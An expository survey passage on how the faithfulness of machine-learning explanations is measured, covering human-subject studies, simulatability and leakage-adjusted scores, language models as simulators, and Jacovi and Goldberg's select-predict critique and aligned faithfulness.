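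Jacovi and Goldberg propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with degrees of faithfulness, so researchers can say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. The degree could vary between models and tasks. A method might explain film-review classifiers well but question-answering systems badly. Similarly, attention weights proved more informative in classifiers that read each word separately. The degree could also vary between inputs, so users could rely on a method for some kinds of text even if it failed on others.

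For each question, Matton and colleagues estimate how much each concept, such as gender or age, affects the model's answers and how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two estimates across concepts, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions. In the nursing example, gender had a large effect but the explanations never mentioned it, which would lower the score. The measure is weak when a question involves few concepts, because with only two, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Matton and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling information across questions.

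Some researchers still use yes-or-no definitions of faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model as faithful on an input only if its reasoning and answer are consistent and altering the reasoning affects what follows. Researchers can still get a graded result from these verdicts by reporting the share of inputs that pass.

Neither kind of score determines how faithful a method must be, and Jacovi and Goldberg left that question to others. Suppose a method explains 95% of a court's risk predictions correctly. That might satisfy an engineer looking for common faults, but among 1,000 defendants, 50 would receive a wrong explanation, and nobody would know which 50. The acceptable error depends on what the explanation is for. Madsen and colleagues' definition includes a tolerance, whose value someone must still choose.

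The scores are also hard to interpret as amounts of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) measures how well an evaluator can predict a model's behaviour from an explanation. It notes that a score such as 0.46 is useful for comparing methods under the same procedure, but does not mean that 46% of the explanation's statements are true. In Ju and colleagues' results, leave-one-out scored 0.541 when the test deleted words and 0.378 when it replaced them, so with a pass mark of 0.5 the same explanations would pass one test and fail the other.

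## What studies with human judges measure

Researchers can test how well an explanation matches a model's behaviour by altering the model or its input, but they need human participants to find out what people gain from the explanation. What such a study measures depends on the participants' task and on what the researchers check their answers against.

| Participants' task | What the researcher checks their answers against | What the score measures |
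|---|---|---|
| Rate explanations or choose between them | Nothing beyond the participants' opinions | Plausibility |
| Decide how far to trust a model or tool | Faults or differences in quality that the researcher knows about | Whether people's trust is justified |
| Do a job with the model's help | The correct answers | Usefulness |
| Predict the model's output | The model's actual output | How much the explanation reveals about the model's behaviour |

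Only the last design tests what people have learned about the model's behaviour, and it needs careful controls.

### Ratings and preferences

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared highlights from two film-review classifiers. Each classifier gave every sentence in a review a weight, and its highlight was the three sentences with the largest weights. One classifier learned its weights only from the labels "positive" and "negative", while the other also learned from passages that people had marked as reasons for the label. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, each with one classifier's highlight, and chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the label.

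The workers compared the two classifiers on 166 reviews. They preferred the one trained on human rationales for 43% of the reviews and the one trained only on labels for 20%, and judged the two equal for 36%. The examples show why more of the preferences went to the classifier trained on rationales. For one favourable review, it selected "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the classifier trained only on labels put most weight on a sentence about the limits of New York society.

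This is good evidence that training on human rationales makes highlights more plausible, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful, because a worker could answer every question without knowing that a classifier was involved. On one dataset, Zhong and colleagues' crowd workers likewise preferred heat-maps that identified the most influential word poorly.

Strout and colleagues used only reviews that both classifiers had labelled correctly. They noticed that in the few reviews both got wrong, the classifier trained on rationales tended to highlight support for its wrong label, while the other more often highlighted support for the correct one. They asked which kind of highlight a user would want. The second might usefully make a user doubt the label, but a user's preference for either kind would not show which sentences led the classifier to its label.

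A medical study shows even more clearly that ratings can be independent of the model. Hospitals record each patient's diagnoses and procedures as standard codes. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built a neural network that predicts these codes from the summary of a hospital stay, using attention to find the most relevant passage for each code. For each of 100 predicted codes, they showed one physician four short passages, each chosen by a different method. The physician marked the passages that adequately explained why the code was there, and could mark the best as highly informative.

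| How the method chose the passage | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the new network | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Word weights in a logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Word scores in an ordinary neural network | 36 | 13 |

The second method picks the four words in the summary that best match the code's official description. It doesn't use a classifier, so it cannot explain how one reached its prediction, yet the physician rated it about as highly as attention. It had an advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues left out codes for which it found no matching words, about 12% of cases in the test set. The other three methods each explain a different classifier, so the scores do not compare explanations of the same model.

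A passage that justifies a code is useful to a clerk checking that code, regardless of how the passage was found. But Mullenbach and colleagues also wanted the system to explain why it had predicted each code, and the physician's judgments cannot show whether attention explains the predictions.

### Trust in models and tools

A person who finds an explanation convincing may trust the model, or the tool that produced the explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists' trust was justified. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. They had planted faults in the data beforehand. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at 38.

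Five participants used SHAP to explain the model. The other six had a generalised additive model, which adds up the values from a separate curve for each feature, all of which a user can look at. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employment under three different names. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today.

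Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious or when the explanations were deliberate nonsense, though more experienced people did so less often.

These results are about the users and do not show that the explanations were unfaithful. An additive model's curves are the functions it adds up, so they describe the model accurately, yet people trusted them too much as well. The jump at age 38 was also a real feature of the model, and a participant who understood the chart could have used it to find the fault in the data.

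In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) added a placebo to a larger experiment. Each of 796 crowd workers saw ten pairs of models that predict the price of Airbnb listings, with a bar chart of the most important features for each model. The workers had to choose the model that would be more accurate in practice. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The final test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. The placebo group saw bar charts of random numbers.

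| Explanation | Correct choices, basic features | Correct choices, eight extra features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Weights of a lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Ridge and lasso are kinds of linear regression, and the workers in those groups saw the models' own weights. With the extra features, both groups did worse than the workers who saw random numbers. The SHAP group did better than the placebo group in both conditions, by three and nine points.

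Dinu and colleagues suggest that workers with no useful information chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown. That strategy would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with the basic features and six of ten with the extra ones, which almost exactly matches the placebo scores. Without the placebo, a researcher might have credited the explanations with a 60% score that workers could also reach when shown random numbers.

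The experiment has two limits. It tested whether people could pick the better model, which is only indirectly related to how much they trusted either one. Dinu and colleagues set out to challenge the assumption that any explanation is better than none, but every worker saw a chart of some kind, so the results do not show how people would have done without one.

The ridge model is linear, so its weights are a faithful account of how it works, yet with the extra features they were less help than noise. Accurate information about a model can be irrelevant to a person's decision or mislead someone who misreads it.

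### Performance on a task

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) measured whether explanations improved people's results in Quizbowl, a trivia game. The question appears one word at a time, with the hardest clues first, and a player can interrupt at any point to answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so players have to balance speed against accuracy.

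Each player had a computer teammate that updated its suggestions every four words of the question. The interface could show the teammate's ten best guesses with scores, passages from the documents behind its top guess (the evidence), and highlights on the important words. Feng and Boyd-Graber switched these three aids on and off at random, which gave eight combinations. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 600 answers from 30 crowd workers, and used a regression to separate the effect of each aid from the effects of the player's skill and the question's difficulty.

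Highlights improved experts' accuracy most, while evidence improved novices' accuracy most. Experts gained more from seeing highlights and evidence together, but novices did not, perhaps because they had too much to read in the time available. Novices answered much later than experts without any aids, but with them answered at about the same point in the question, though less accurately. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that novices trusted the computer too much, whereas experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

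Two questions show how evidence can lead people to accept or reject a correct guess. Twelve experts answered a question about Thoreau's essay "Civil Disobedience". The three who saw the evidence all answered correctly before the halfway point, while no expert without it answered correctly until 72% of the question had appeared. On another question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, but its evidence mentioned that a preface to his book was "not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess and answered wrongly.

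Feng and Boyd-Graber say they are testing how well explanations communicate with people, and they leave faithfulness to later work. They chose a simple linear system so that they could read off its important words and documents directly. The usefulness of the aids still varied with the player and the combination shown, so usefulness must depend on more than faithfulness. The evidence could also help players by informing them about the question itself. A player can learn something relevant from a passage about Thoreau and the poll tax, whether or not the passage influenced the computer's guess.

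Written explanations have done less well in this kind of test. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, found that explanations from the language models of the time were far from satisfactory at helping lay people answer questions. A model's accuracy on the questions was a poor predictor of whether its explanations would help.

### Predicting the model's output

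Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from tests of faithfulness, but they accept forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output, as a way to measure fidelity. These positions are consistent because the researcher scores each prediction against the model's output. Someone who thinks a director's name is a ridiculous reason to call a film good can still use the highlight "Lindqvist" to predict the film classifier's output.

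The method can produce results that partly agree with tests that involve no people. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed crowd workers film reviews and newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 words highlighted, and asked them to guess a neural network's output. The highlighted words were chosen by LIME, by two other explanation methods or at random. Nguyen included many texts that the network had misclassified and told the workers that it could make mistakes. In one misclassified review, the highlights included "funniest" and "hilarious", which described the actor Steve Martin's other work, although this film had disappointed the reviewer.

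Nguyen also ran erasure tests on the same methods. She had to delete an average of 68% of the words in a film review to change the network's label when she chose them at random, but only 7% when she followed LIME's ranking at its most thorough setting. The erasure scores correlated moderately with the results from the crowd workers, and Nguyen found that other factors also affected the workers' judgements. The correlation makes it more likely that both tests capture something about the model, but it is too weak for either test to replace the other.

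An explanation can be faithful and still get a low simulation score. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete printout of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but that nobody could use it to predict the model's answers. People also rely on their own knowledge when they make predictions. If a model's explanation is "omnivores can use chopsticks", a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to say that pigs can use chopsticks. If the model mistakenly treats pigs as herbivores, it could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation.

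High scores can also mislead, because readers may guess the output from the input alone. Almost anyone would expect a classifier to label "A dull, lifeless film about a long summer" negative, with or without an explanation. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who ignores the explanations and always gives the true label will score 90%.

The explanation may also reveal the model's output. Anyone who reads "This review is positive because the critic loved the acting" can predict the output, even if the acting had no effect on it. A false explanation of this kind would score well in a simulation study.

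### Controls for guessing and leaks

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to deal with both problems. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions about two neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews and one that predicted income from census records.

In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. The new inputs came without explanations, which could have given away the model's outputs. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input, the model's output and a slightly edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. The student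 did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

In both tests, the first round measured how well students could guess without explanations. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time, and a student who always gave the true label would therefore score only 50% in the forward test. They required a prediction for every input so that a method could not do well by helping with only a few easy cases.

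Under these conditions, most explanations made little measurable difference. Hase and Bansal tested LIME, three other methods, and a combination of all four. LIME raised students' accuracy on census records by 11 percentage points. The prototype method, which explains an output by pointing to a similar known example, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by nearly 10 points. No other improvement was statistically clear. On film reviews, where students averaged 63% without explanations, the largest gain was under 4 points.

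Even the two positive results are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal report 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one would be expected to reach their threshold for significance by chance if the explanations had no effect. The study could also easily have missed moderate benefits, since the margins of error were around 10 points, and some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the explained examples.

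An explanation can be true but unhelpful. In one failure, the film-review model labelled a sentence that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and a method called Anchor gave the rule that similar sentences are usually positive when they contain "bittersweet". The edited sentence replaced that word with "teary", among other changes, and the model labelled it negative. The rule could be perfectly accurate, but it applies only to sentences that contain "bittersweet".

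Separating the explained inputs from the test inputs is harder with written explanations, which usually concern a single case. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that uses the same input for both but takes leaks into account. An explanation counts as leaking if a reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. For each input, let dᵢ be 1 if the reader predicts correctly only with the explanation, −1 if the reader predicts correctly only without it, and 0 otherwise. The score is then

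LAS = ½ (average dᵢ for leaking explanations + average dᵢ for the others).

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 60 to 80, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, they lower it from 12 to 10, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises from 72% to 90%, but the LAS is only 7.5 points, the average of the changes in the two groups.

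Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence implies another. They used a language model as the reader so that they could process enough examples. The table shows some of their results on the commonsense questions.

| Who wrote the explanation | Reader's accuracy with the explanation | LAS |
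|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A system that explains every option before choosing | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model that answers first and then explains | 92.3% | −1.3 |

The last model had the highest accuracy, but its LAS was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have ranked its explanations above those written by people.

The adjustment does not fully remove the effect of leaks. For leaking explanations, the score compares a reader who has seen the leak with one who has not, so the leak itself can still produce a gain. In one example, the question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the model chose "exhaustion". Its explanation, that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, leaked the answer but still received the maximum score of 1. Averaging the leaking and non-leaking groups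 equally limits the effect of leaks when they are common.

### Whether people know which explanations help

Hase and Bansal tested whether people can tell which explanations help them predict a model, which would let researchers use ratings in place of simulation. They asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict whether students answered correctly, even though this question, unlike the one Strout and colleagues asked, is about the model. On census records, students gave the combined explanations an average rating of 5.1, the second highest, but these explanations raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

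The study does not rule out a relationship between ratings and accuracy. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. An increase of five points per step would add up to a large difference across a seven-point scale.

Two other studies had similar results. Hase and colleagues collected 902 crowd ratings of written explanations and found no clear relationship between the ratings and LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.012 between plausibility and simulation accuracy. Plausibility ratings from different people correlated at 0.388, so random noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain the near-zero result.

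Because studies with people are expensive, researchers have often instead measured automatically how closely a model's explanation resembles one a person wrote. The usual measure, BLEU, counts shared words and phrases. Researchers have then treated the score as a measure of overall quality, which merges plausibility with usefulness and faithfulness. Hase and colleagues found that BLEU did not correlate with LAS, and Joshi and colleagues found that similarity to human explanations was a poor indicator of whether an explanation would help people answer questions. An explanation can even get a higher BLEU score because it is wrong about the model. If annotators chose answer A and the model chose B, an explanation that supports A will probably resemble the human one more closely than one that supports B.

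### Language models as readers

Simulation studies also cost less if a language model replaces the human readers. Chen and colleagues tested this substitution by comparing GPT-4's predictions with those of human readers. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (kappa of 0.49 versus 0.50).

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies the idea to 18 language models from 2025. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave a company, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how that model would answer a second case that differed in one or two details. The second cases came from real records where possible, which avoided strange or impossible combinations of details. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

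The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If readers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, and the score is 33%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so the best explanations reduced the number of readers' mistakes by roughly a third. This is a net reduction, because an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The readers' accuracy rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points.

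These results show that the explanations contain information about how the models behave. The baseline without explanations shows that readers were not only guessing from the cases. But an explanation might help for reasons unrelated to how the model reached its answer. For example, it might state a sensible rule that most models would follow anyway, such as that chest pain suggests heart disease.

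*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that gave the same answer. The table shows average scores for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
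| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than those from other models, and the differences were statistically clear. The paper takes this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was only 2 to 4 points, and another model's explanation, written without access to the first model's workings, provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and the main evidence for it is the small remainder.

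That remainder still concerns outputs, so it has the same limits as any fidelity score. The results behind the averages also vary widely by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation.

Explanations that help one language model predict another's answers may be less useful to a person. When Hase and colleagues took the reader's role themselves for 600 examples, they were better than a language model at predicting people's answers but worse at predicting a model's answers, with an average difference of about 13 percentage points.

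## How people read causes and intentions into highlights

A reader who sees two marked words in a film review still has to work out what the marks mean. The words might be the only ones the classifier used, the ones that affected it most, or ones that a program picked afterwards to support the label. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020; journal version 2021) that readers decide by treating the model as if it had human intentions. An explanation can therefore mislead people even if it meets the usual standard of faithfulness.

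### A model in two parts

The argument starts from a design called select-predict. One component, the selector, marks some of the words in a text. Another, the predictor, receives only the marked words and chooses the label. For a text x, the selector produces a mask h, with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word. The model's output is

m(x) = mₚ(h ⊙ x),

where mₚ is the predictor and ⊙ means blanking out the words with a 0. Ju and colleagues' two-part film-review classifier has this design.

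Researchers called such highlights faithful by construction, because the predictor provably has no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether people could use the highlights. Someone disputing a decision might want to show that the model did not use an important passage. A developer might want to know whether the model selected the wrong words or made a wrong prediction from the right ones. Both need the highlights to mean what they appear to mean, and in a select-predict model there are several ways they can fail to.

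### Answers hidden in the pattern

Training usually rewards the selector and the predictor together for getting the label right, and nothing stops the selector from working out the label itself and encoding it in the positions of the words it marks. For example, it could mark words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. The predictor could then read the label from the positions and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, one that carries information in a form its readers would not expect. Highlighted commas could stand for one label and highlighted full stops for another, or a highlight with nothing informative in it could stand for a default label.

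To test whether the patterns contained such information, they trained a separate classifier to recover a model's label from the mask alone, without any words. They tested three select-predict models. The models by Lei and colleagues (2016) and Bastings and colleagues (2019) train the selector and predictor together, while FRESH (2020) trains them one after the other. The table shows the percentage of labels recovered, with gaps where training failed.

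| Model | IMDB film reviews | Film-review sentences | News topics | Medical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 33.33 |
| Lei and colleagues | 69.11 | 59.7 | 41.4 | 33.45 |
| Bastings and colleagues | – | 62.8 | 42.4 | – |
| FRESH | 54.23 | 52.22 | 35.35 | 38.88 |

On IMDB, the pattern was enough to recover 69.11% of one model's decisions. This shows that the predictor is not guaranteed to ignore the pattern, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that it does not prove the predictor uses it.

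Some of the effect may well arise without the selector learning to signal the label to the predictor. If unhappy reviewers tend to state their verdict in the first line and happy ones in the last, a selector that marks the verdict will produce different patterns for the two labels. FRESH supports this reading, since its training never adjusts the selector to suit the predictor, yet its patterns also predict the label better than chance. The chance figures may also be too low. If a model gives one label more often than the others, always guessing that label would beat them.

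A second experiment tried to predict models' decisions from only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of capital letters, commas, brackets and similar marks. On IMDB, these recovered 57.83% of the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model, compared with 51.22% for the same counts taken from the full text. Every model's highlights beat this full-text baseline on every dataset tested, though sometimes by little more than a percentage point. Again, the information was available to the predictor, but the experiment does not show that the predictor used it.

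Better evidence came from an experiment on images. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a select-predict method called L2X to recognise handwritten digits while passing only one pixel to the predictor. It was right 96.0% of the time. A single pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, so the answer must have come from which pixel the selector chose. Jethani and colleagues also proved that the best-scoring solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and training penalises longer selections.

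They also propose EVAL-X, a way to detect the problem. A researcher trains a new predictor on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. These random patterns carry no information about the label, so the new predictor cannot learn a code from them, and a highlight that relies on a code will score badly. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls the problem label leakage and distinguishes it from feature leakage, in which the selection reveals the values of features it leaves out.

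### A highlight that omits the reason

A highlight can also mislead when the marked words look perfectly sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg invent this review:

> Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short.

Suppose training has rewarded the selector for imitating human highlights. Suppose also that "Iran" predicts a negative label more reliably than "disappointed" in the training reviews, but annotators avoid marking a country's name as a reason. The selector can then mark "disappointed" because the review contains "Iran", and the predictor labels the review negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label to positive, but nobody could tell this from the highlight.

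An example with invented numbers shows why the predictor adapts to this. Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain "disappointed" and only 600 of them are negative, partly because people also write "not disappointed". Of these 1,000 reviews, 100 also mention Iran, and 90 of those are negative. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when "Iran" is also present, the predictor receives the word in just those 100 reviews and learns that it signals a negative review 90% of the time. The selector has made the word as informative as "Iran".

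Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. When they write of "the inherent incentive of the model to lie", they attribute intent to the model, which is the habit they are studying. Training rewards accurate labels and human-looking highlights, and a dominant selector provides both without any intent to deceive.

The Iran case is hypothetical, and they did not look for a dominant selector in a real model. Jethani and colleagues later proved that training can favour a very similar selector. In their example, a model predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide, while a normal result may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can check the troponin result and pass on only the relevant scan, so troponin affects every prediction but never appears in an explanation.

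It is debatable whether these cases show that faithfulness is insufficient. Under the definition in Jacovi and Goldberg's first paper, an explanation must reflect the model's reasoning, and the selector is part of the model. "Disappointed" is then an unfaithful explanation of the label, because it leaves out the word that made the difference. The design guarantees only that the predictor saw no words except the marked ones, which readers could easily mistake for a guarantee that the highlight reflects the whole model's reasoning.

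### Causes and intentions

Jacovi and Goldberg turned to psychology to explain why readers make such mistakes. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a silent film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. In one experiment, they asked 34 participants to write down what happened. According to *Agent tracking*, an article about how people identify living and social agents, all but one described the shapes as living agents or as people with mental states.

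In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, Tim Miller concludes that people will probably expect software to be explained in the terms they use to explain one another, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Psychologists call this social attribution, and it concerns how observers perceive behaviour, whatever its real causes. Miller also argues that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is not necessarily an explanation, since most lay users could not interpret it.

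Jacovi and Goldberg divide an explanation into two parts. Causal attribution, which they equate with faithfulness, identifies the steps that led to a decision. Social attribution adds an intention behind those steps. For example, if a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine form, a user may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men, although it has no system of beliefs. They say that researchers had worked on the causal part but neglected the social one.

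Jacovi and Goldberg describe causal attribution and social attribution as equally important components of human explanations, but this pairing is not standard in the psychology they draw on. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same literature, treats social attribution as the class of causal attribution that people apply to social behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people read intentions into models.

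### Summary or evidence

It seems especially natural to read a highlight as either a summary or evidence. Someone who marks a textbook before an exam is summarizing it without knowing what the questions will be, while a lawyer who marks a contract is collecting evidence for a conclusion already reached. The table shows what each reading implies, according to Jacovi and Goldberg.

| What the reader assumes about the marked text | Summary | Evidence |
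|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision | | Yes |
| The model selected it after deciding | | Yes |
| It is enough to make the decision | Yes | Yes |
| The model selected it regardless of the decision | Yes | |
| The model selected it before deciding | Yes | |
| It includes all the information behind the decision | Yes | |

A long, mixed review of a book holder illustrates the difference. Two fictional models both label it positive, but one highlights only the word "nice", while the other highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. If a seller claimed that the product's sturdiness did not affect the label, nobody could check this from "nice", because the model's selector may have weighed the sturdiness before picking that word. The longer highlight seems to offer a better answer, but only if its selector was actually summarising the review.

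In their view, a select-predict model guarantees none of the six assumptions. A highlight is a true summary only if the selector has no access to the final task, and they knew of no such model. It is evidence only if the decision comes first, but the design puts the decision last. They suggest that in practice the process may become "predict-select-predict", with a hidden decision at the start. The third assumption is a partial exception, because the predictor does reach its label from the highlight alone. But if the predictor is reading a code in the pattern of highlighted words, that code is sufficient for the label, rather than the words themselves.

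This leads to their definition of **aligned faithfulness**. An explanation method is faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the decision. It is also aligned if the model and the method behave the way people will assume from the explanation. The definition also covers models assembled from named components. If a component labelled "count" does something other than counting, a diagram of the components can show the steps in the correct order and still mislead people who read the labels.

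Alignment differs from plausibility because a reader can find the name "Lindqvist" an unconvincing reason to praise a film and still correctly understand that the name produced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal, partly on ethical grounds.

The definition is hard to apply because a researcher must first know what readers assume. The assumptions in the table come from Jacovi and Goldberg's analysis, and they did not ask any readers. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) offers a more practical version, which divides an explanation into evidence, such as an attention weight, and an interpretation of that evidence, such as "this weight shows how important the word was". A researcher can write down the interpretation and test whether it is true of the model without first finding out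 how many readers share it.

### Choosing the highlight after the decision

As a remedy, Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps, in a design they call **predict-select-verify**. The predictor first reads the whole text and chooses a label, ŷ = mₚ(x). The selector then picks a highlight h, subject to the condition

mₚ(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

In other words, the predictor must give the same label when it sees only the highlight as it gives for the full text. This test resembles ERASER's sufficiency score, but its result is yes or no. The predictor has to handle incomplete text, so they use BERT, which learned language by predicting hidden words, and include randomly highlighted texts when they train it for the task.

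In the new order, the predictor labels the full text before the selector picks a highlight, so the highlight cannot pass an answer to the predictor and selection cannot lower accuracy. Some select-predict models had lost accuracy. Lei and colleagues' model made 22% more errors on IMDB than a comparable model that read the full text, although Glockner and colleagues' sentence-selecting model lost almost no accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg say that readers can now correctly take the highlight as evidence for the decision.

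But a highlight can support a decision without having caused it. Take the invented film classifier and the review "Lindqvist has made a warm, funny film about a slow summer", which it labels positive mainly because of the director's name. The review has 11 words, so there are 2,048 possible highlights, counting the empty one. Of these, 1,792 produce a positive sum and pass the verification step, and 768 of those leave out "Lindqvist". One of the 768 is "warm, funny", which passes even though it omits the main reason for the label.

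The Iran problem can also arise in another way. A predictor that reads the whole review might label it negative because of "Iran", and the selector could then highlight "disappointed". The predictor might well label that word negative too, so the highlight would meet the condition even though the reader would not learn about "Iran". The condition is even weaker if the predictor has a default label. If the film classifier added a small positive constant to every sum, "about, summer" would pass as evidence for a positive review.

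Jacovi and Goldberg accept part of this. They say the highlight is not presented as all the evidence the predictor considered, and that many highlights are likely to satisfy the condition. They therefore want the selector to choose one that people will find meaningful.

### Explaining one label against another

Their method of choosing relies on the idea that an explanation usually answers the question "why this rather than that?" In their example, "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation if the alternative was drinking nothing, but it explains very little if the alternative was tea, because tea would also have quenched his thirst. Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

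For a classifier, the fact is the predicted label c and the foil is another label ĉ. The user picks a foil and marks a highlight h that seems to support it. If the predictor does not predict ĉ from h alone, the user learns that the model does not use those words as the user expected. If it does, the program searches for the shortest highlight that contains h and that the predictor labels c. The added words explain why the model predicted c rather than ĉ. An automatic version replaces the user's highlight with the longest one that the predictor labels ĉ.

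One of their examples is a news story headed "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". The correct topic was business, but the model chose science and technology. With business as the foil, the automatic procedure found that the model would have answered "business" without the headline. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to change the answer to science and technology.

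This tells a developer more than a verified highlight does, because the two inputs differ by one word and get different labels, so the added word clearly made the difference. The cause is less clear in the original story, where all three words were present. Removing "Users" alone might change nothing, since the other two would remain. Miller's survey describes such cases as having multiple sufficient causes. "Siemens" is also the first word of the article's body, so the model's answer changed when the name appeared a second time. The highlight does not explain why.

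Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrate the method on a few news stories that the model had misclassified. They do not report how often it gives a useful answer, and they did not test its highlights or any others on readers. They only "theorize" that aligned explanations will help people predict what a model does. The later studies of readers described below, all co-authored by Goldberg, test how accurately people read explanations, but not whether people take a highlight to be a summary or evidence.

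### How people judge marked words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read a heat-map's scores correctly. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in varying depths, and told them that a model was classifying the sentiment. The workers rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important it had been to the model. The shading was random, so it could not systematically favour long words, emotional words or any other kind. If people relied on the shading alone, a word's other features should not have affected its rating.

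The depth of the colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people mostly understood the display. But among words with the same shading, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words with strong positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings than neutral ones, which suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One worker couldn't see why a full stop shaded red would be important and gave it only a 3.

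A second study used German sentences, a fact-checking task and 25 participants, and a third used 60 participants and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Some of the other effects did not recur, including the effect of emotional meaning in the third study. In that study, Schuff and colleagues also tested a bar above each word in place of the shading. This removed the effect of word length, probably because long words no longer had a larger coloured area. Most of the other distortions remained.

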